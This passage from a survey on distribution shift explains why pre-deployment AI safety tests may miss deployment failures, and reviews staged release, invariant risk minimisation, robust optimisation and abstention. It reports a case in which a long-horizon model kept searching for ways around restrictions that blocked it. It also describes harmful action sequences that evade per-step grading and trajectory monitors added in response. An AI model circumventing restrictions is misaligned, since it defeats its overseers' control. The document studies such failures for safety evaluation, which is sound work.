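The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts between the two. Suppose the tests did not include a kind of query that makes up one in 1,000 deployment queries and elicits the behaviour half the time. A deployment of 100,000 queries would include about 100 of these, and the highest elicitation probability would be at least 50%, not 2%. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often be representative, but they note that attackers adapt to a model and that users try new things as models improve. Their experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while deployed models handle billions of queries.

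Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. This method, which is importance weighting with known weights, could measure rarer failures with the same number of replies. But it can still find only failures that past conversations elicit.

### Longer tasks and staged release

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. When restrictions blocked the model, it sometimes kept searching until it found a way around them, whereas earlier models had stopped. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep following instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. It then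 restored limited access.

OpenAI concluded that tests should reflect the distribution and length of the tasks that models carry out in real use. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action at each step, a 50-step test ends in harm 0.5% of the time and a 5,000-step task 39% of the time. Developers could in principle extrapolate from short tests if the risk per step stayed constant, but OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long tasks, which suggests that the risk can rise. The inputs at step 5,000 also include thousands of earlier steps, which a 50-step test can't reproduce. Some of the harmful sequences consisted of steps that each looked acceptable, so grading single actions would have missed them.

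The evidence that the new safeguards work is limited. OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, though OpenAI gives no rates, and it judged what they missed to be of low severity. Because these incidents prompted the safeguards, the test doesn't show how well they handle new ones. OpenAI also says it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

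The case does support staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group, watches it closely and expands access only if nothing serious goes wrong. Staged release produces outcomes from the deployment distribution itself, which no earlier test could do. If 3,000 tasks chosen at random from the group's use cause no harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the harm rate for that group is below 0.1%, without assuming anything about how earlier tests relate to real use. This requires a monitor that can recognise harm, because any harm it misses is counted as a success.

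Staged release is much less useful against rare disasters. To show with the same confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million tasks, a developer would need about 30 million tasks without such a failure. Failures during a staged release also affect real systems, so the method suits harms that people can notice and reverse. Each expansion also brings in new users with new tasks, so the experience of a company's own engineers supports a wider release only to the extent that the public's tasks resemble theirs.

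## Methods that rely on other assumptions

A developer who doubts the covariate shift assumption can try to replace it with another. Every replacement must still assume some link between training and deployment, and most reduce accuracy, precision or the number of inputs the model can answer.

### Invariance across training environments

A network trained to tell cows from camels may learn that a green background means a cow, because most cows in its training photographs stand in pastures. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed exposing such shortcuts by separating the data by source, or "environment". If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's do, the link between grass and cows varies, while a cow's shape indicates a cow in both. Practitioners usually shuffle the photographs together, which loses the information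 about which links vary between environments.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ on which a single classifier w is the best possible in every training environment e:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

For the usual losses, this means the average outcome given Φ(x) is the same in all the training environments. IRM therefore applies something close to the covariate shift assumption to Φ(X) instead of X. It can check this assumption across the training environments, but has to assume it also holds in deployment. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty is large if scaling all the predictions up or down would improve them in some environment.

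In an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both covariates gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both, so IRM should keep X₁ and drop X₂. Dropping X₂ raises the mean squared error in the first training environment from 0.91 to 10, but it protects the predictions from changes to X₂ in deployment. If something set X₂ to a million, the regression on both covariates would predict a Y of over 900,000.

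Two environments were enough to reveal one unstable covariate. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove that in a linear model IRM generally needs more environments than there are unstable features. Suppose that, as signs of a cow, grass has strength 1 in one country and 3 in another, while fences have strengths 3 and 1. Their sum has strength 4 in both countries. It passes the test for invariance and lowers the training error, so IRM uses it. Data from a third country could show that the sum is unstable, but photographs may have thousands of unstable features.

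Even many training environments may not help when the representation is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the unstable features near the training environments and uses them everywhere else. With 1,000 unstable features, it can match the ideal invariant predictor on all but about one in 37 trillion training inputs. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary model on nearly every input. If the unstable correlations reverse there, it is almost always wrong. This is a failure of overlap, and having several training environments doesn't fix it unless they roughly cover the new one.

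When environments are similar, the practical penalty can also accept a shortcut that predicts well, according to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025). There may also be several invariant predictors, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that the one that performs best in training can perform badly in other environments.

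### The record against ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven image datasets, holding out one environment at a time for testing. The comparison involved training 45,900 networks. The table gives accuracy in the held-out environments for three of the methods. Group DRO is a worst-case method that gives more weight to environments with larger errors.

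| Images, and data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven collections, held-out training data | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| All seven collections, deployment labels | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| Coloured digits, held-out training data | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Coloured digits, deployment labels | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |

The relationship between colour and label in the coloured digits changes between environments, which is the problem IRM was designed for. IRM beat ordinary training on these digits by almost 12 points, but only when the researchers chose its settings using labels from the hidden environment. A model that relies on colour scores well on held-out training data, just as the wrong straight line did earlier.

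Later comparisons have mostly agreed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites similar findings on a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts and in federated learning, and *ERM++* (2023) reports that better-tuned ordinary training beat all the then-recent methods on the same testbed. For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on combinations of inputs such as video and sound. The best specialised method beat ordinary training by one percentage point on sentiment analysis (66.6% against 65.6%) but by about eight on diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%). They did not test IRM.

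Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found more favourable evidence for IRM in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They built shortcuts into three collections of texts, for example by inserting a word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test texts, the shortcut always pointed to the wrong label. IRM beat ordinary training on these texts in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on texts like those in training.

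These tests were designed to satisfy IRM's assumptions, since the shortcut varied between environments while the rest of the task stayed the same. Having two environments and only one shortcut may also meet Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition. In simulations in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), more diverse environments improved both ordinary training and IRM, and IRM improved more on the worst group. Developers who have a particular shortcut in mind and data in which its strength varies therefore have a reason to try IRM, but ordinary training is still hard to outperform when the shift is unknown.

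### Planning for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single deployment distribution with a set Q of possible ones and minimises the worst risk in the set:

$$\min_h\max_{q\in Q}R_q(h)$$

If the deployment environment is in Q, the risk there is no higher than the worst risk over Q. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a predictor that is wrong 30% of the time in every environment with one that is never wrong in half of them and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training on pooled data selects the second, whose average error is 25%. A worst-case method selects the first, whose error is 5 points higher on average but 20 points lower in the worst environment.

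For the hospital, Q could contain every possible mix of young and old patients. The model's error rate is 5% on young patients and 30% on old patients, so its overall error is at most 30% in any town where those rates hold. This guarantee requires no importance weights. But in Town B, the model's error rate on old patients is 50%, and its true overall error of 36.5% exceeds the guarantee because Q did not include conditional shift.

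Adding distributions to Q extends the guarantee to them but makes the predictor more conservative. Group DRO includes only the training environments, which limits the protection it adds. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, its solution satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses. In their regression example, minimising any such average still gives X₂ a large coefficient. This is consistent with the weak results of robust methods on tabular data described earlier.

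Minimax prediction under covariate shift goes further, because it allows the worst possible labels and not just the worst mix of inputs. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, describe it as a game. The predictor tries to minimise its loss on deployment inputs, while an adversary chooses the conditional to maximise that loss. The adversary's only constraint is that certain averages, such as the average age of patients with complications, must match the training data. With log loss, the solution is

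$$\hat P(y\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}{w(x)}\right)$$

where φ contains the features whose averages have to match, θ contains fitted parameters and w(x) is the importance weight. A large weight means that training offers little evidence about x, and it pushes the prediction towards 50%. If the classifier gives a label a probability of 88% at a weight of 1, the same exponent divided by 7, the weight of the hospital's old patients, gives 57%.

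This protects against confident mistakes, but with many covariates it can make almost every prediction uncertain. In the earlier example of 1,000 features that each move by 0.1 standard deviations, the median deployment input has a weight of about 150, which would reduce the 88% prediction to 50.3%. Liu and Ziebart call such predictions too conservative. Their remedy requires the user to assume how far each group of features generalises beyond the training data. Assuming full generalisation gives ordinary importance weighting, and assuming none gives the cautious predictor. In their two-dimensional illustration, an assumption between these two had the lowest loss.

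### From one estimate to an interval

Earlier, a limit on how far error rates could rise gave an upper bound on the deployment error. If the limit applies in both directions, a single risk estimate becomes an interval. Suppose the odds of an error, r/(1 − r), differ between the hospital and the town by at most a factor of Γ for patients of the same age group. With Γ = 2, the odds can halve or double:

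| | Young | Old | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds halved | 2.6% | 17.6% | 13.1% |
| No conditional shift | 5.0% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| Odds doubled | 9.5% | 46.2% | 35.2% |

The last column weights the groups by their shares in the town, 30% and 70%. With accurate weights and unlimited hospital records, one can conclude only that the error lies between 13.1% and 35.2%. Sampling error widens the interval.

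The calculation can also start from the largest error the town will accept. If that is 30%, the model is acceptable as long as Γ is below about 1.53, so people who know both places can discuss whether the odds could rise by half, though they may well disagree. In the earlier example of unrecorded kidney disease, the odds of complications rose by a factor of 4.6. Town B, where the odds of an error among old patients are 2.3 times as high as at the hospital, also lies outside the interval for Γ = 2.

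Data from past deployments can replace some of the guesswork. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026) treats the bias of an estimate as a random draw that differs from place to place. Suppose the developer of the hospital's model has already installed it in 25 other towns and later measured its true error in each.

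1. In each earlier town, subtract the true error from the estimate made in advance.
2. Let b be the average difference. Let s² be the variance of the differences, minus the part that sampling error explains.
3. For a new estimate R̂ with standard error σ, report the 95% interval

$$\hat R-b\pm1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$$

If past estimates were 2 points too low on average and s is 5 points, the adjusted interval for the estimate of 22.5%, which has a standard error of 3.8 points, runs from 12.2% to 36.8%. Without the adjustment, it would run from 15.1% to 29.9%. With a hundred times as many hospital records, the adjusted interval would still run from 14.7% to 34.3%, because most of its uncertainty comes from differences between towns.

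The method assumes that the new town's bias comes from the same distribution as the earlier towns' biases, and the interval formula assumes that this distribution is normal. The 95% coverage is an average over possible biases, so it isn't guaranteed for a town unlike the earlier ones. With few earlier towns, b and s are uncertain, and Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues offer a bootstrap version that accounts for this. In their simulations, when the covariate shift assumption held and the weights were exact, the adjustment hardly widened the intervals.

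The adjustment was also tested on a classifier that estimated the share of toxic comments on 25 news sites, treating each site in turn as new. With the adjustment, 96% of the intervals overlapped with an interval computed from real labels, up from 64% without it. Overlap is a lenient test, since two intervals can overlap even when one of them misses the true share. The adjustment also increased the average width from 0.5 to 1.3 times that of the interval from real labels, so labelling the new site's comments would have given a more precise estimate.

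### Refusing some inputs

The impossibility theorems described earlier apply to algorithms that must make a prediction for every input. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2020 that learning becomes possible for arbitrary training and deployment inputs if the algorithm may withhold predictions. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) builds on this model, called PQ-learning after the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q.

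The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and outputs a classifier that answers 0, 1 or "refuse". With high probability, two things must hold:

- At most a share ε of deployment inputs get a wrong answer.
- The classifier would refuse at most a share ε of training inputs.

Neither condition directly limits refusals in deployment, because no method could if the two sets of inputs were completely different. The share of inputs refused in deployment is at most ε plus the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. If ε is 1%, the learner may refuse all of the town's patients over 90, since the hospital has none, but not all old patients, who make up 10% of the hospital's patients. The error rate is a share of all inputs, including refused ones. If the classifier refuses 60% of inputs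 and is wrong on 1% of all inputs, it is wrong on 2.5% of those it answers.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm looks for rival classifiers that agree with the training labels but disagree on deployment inputs, and refuses the inputs in dispute. The earlier quadratics, which disagreed only away from the training points, show why this makes sense. Finding the rivals requires an algorithm that copes with arbitrary label noise, which can be computationally hard. Kalai and Kanade's method, Slice-and-Dice, needs less:

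1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data.
2. Separate the inputs that it labels 0 from those that it labels 1.
3. Within each group, repeatedly train classifiers to pick out deployment inputs that are clearly unlike training inputs, with very few false alarms on the latter.
4. Refuse whatever any of these classifiers picks out.

Both methods assume that one fixed function labels every input in training and deployment, and that this function belongs to a known class of limited complexity. This is the covariate shift assumption with a well-specified class and no label noise. Abstaining removes only the need for overlap, so it doesn't protect against the conditional shift in Town B. The assumption of a fixed labeling function also fits hospital outcomes poorly, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

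In testable learning with distribution shift, introduced by Adam Klivans and colleagues, an algorithm tests the training and deployment inputs, then either rejects the whole deployment sample or outputs a classifier with a guarantee on its deployment error. The test must accept with high probability when the two input distributions are the same, which rules out a test that always rejects. The algorithm has no deployment labels, so the guarantee still requires that some rule be accurate in both environments, a condition Ben-David et al. express as a small λ.

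### A small set of deployment labels

Deployment labels help with learning as well as testing. In the example of the quadratics, one noiseless label at x = 2 determines the correct prediction there, which no number of training labels could do. In one standard benchmark, networks trained on other kinds of picture have to recognise cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the easiest solution in practice would be to label a few cartoons.

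Samory Kpotufe and Guillaume Martinet worked out how much deployment labels are worth when the covariate shift assumption holds but training inputs are thin where deployment inputs are common. They describe the mismatch by an exponent γ. Within a small distance r of a deployment input, the share of training inputs is smaller than the share of deployment inputs by a factor of about r^γ. A rough argument for a nearest-neighbour method with d covariates, ignoring constants, gives the exchange rate:

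1. Averaging the labels within distance r of an input causes a bias of about r if the true probability changes smoothly. The noise is about one over the square root of the number of labels averaged.
2. With m deployment labels, about m·r^d lie within that distance. Bias and noise balance when r is m^(−1/(2+d)).
3. With n training labels, only about n·r^(d+γ) do, and the balance is at n^(−1/(2+d+γ)).
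4. The two errors are equal when

$$m=n^{(2+d)/(2+d+\gamma)}$$

With two covariates and γ = 2, a million training labels are about as useful as 10,000 deployment labels. Halving the error takes 64 times as many training labels or 16 times as many deployment labels. If γ is 0, as it is when the density ratio is bounded, the two kinds of label differ in usefulness by at most a constant factor, so a few dozen deployment labels would add little to a million training labels.

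Under conditional shift this calculation no longer applies, because training labels can be misleading however many there are. Labels from the deployment environment can help, as 32 of them did in the worst pairs of American regions. But someone has to obtain those outcomes, which may take months in medicine, and the first patients have to rely on a model without them.

### Agents that ask for help

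Instead of refusing an input, an agent can stop, take a safe default action or ask a person. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter might find a vase in the way. Its training is consistent with both breaking the vase and going around it, so even a better algorithm couldn't learn which to do from the same data. The robot could find out by asking a person, and the answer would also be a label from the deployment environment. Unlike in DAgger, the agent decides when it needs a label.

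Benjamin Plaut and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can avoid catastrophic mistakes by consulting a mentor, while its performance approaches the mentor's and the rate at which it asks questions falls towards zero. When no mentor is available, quitting may be enough. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues told language-model agents that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harm. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.4 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03.

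The main objection is that the agent must recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues tested this on CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past the coin to the end of the level. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did worse than a simple rule that the agent should ask for help if it had not finished a level after a long time. The change is hard to detect because the coin, walls and enemies all look as they did in training, and only the coin's position is new.

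The simple rule detects a lack of success, which is useful when failure is slow and harmless, but it would react too late to stop an agent that deletes the wrong files in its first minute. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss a conditional shift. For irreversible actions, a developer can require approval every time instead of relying on the agent's judgement, though this leads to many unnecessary questions.

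Asking for help also requires someone who knows the answer and can give it in time. The mentor in the CoinRun experiments was an agent trained on the new levels. A developer facing an unforeseen situation would not have such an agent. Doing nothing until help arrives is safe for a coffee robot but not for a car in the fast lane. An agent that has learned to pursue the wrong goal may not ask at all. Plaut and colleagues propose making asking part of training, so that the agent stays uncertain about its goal and has a reason to ask.
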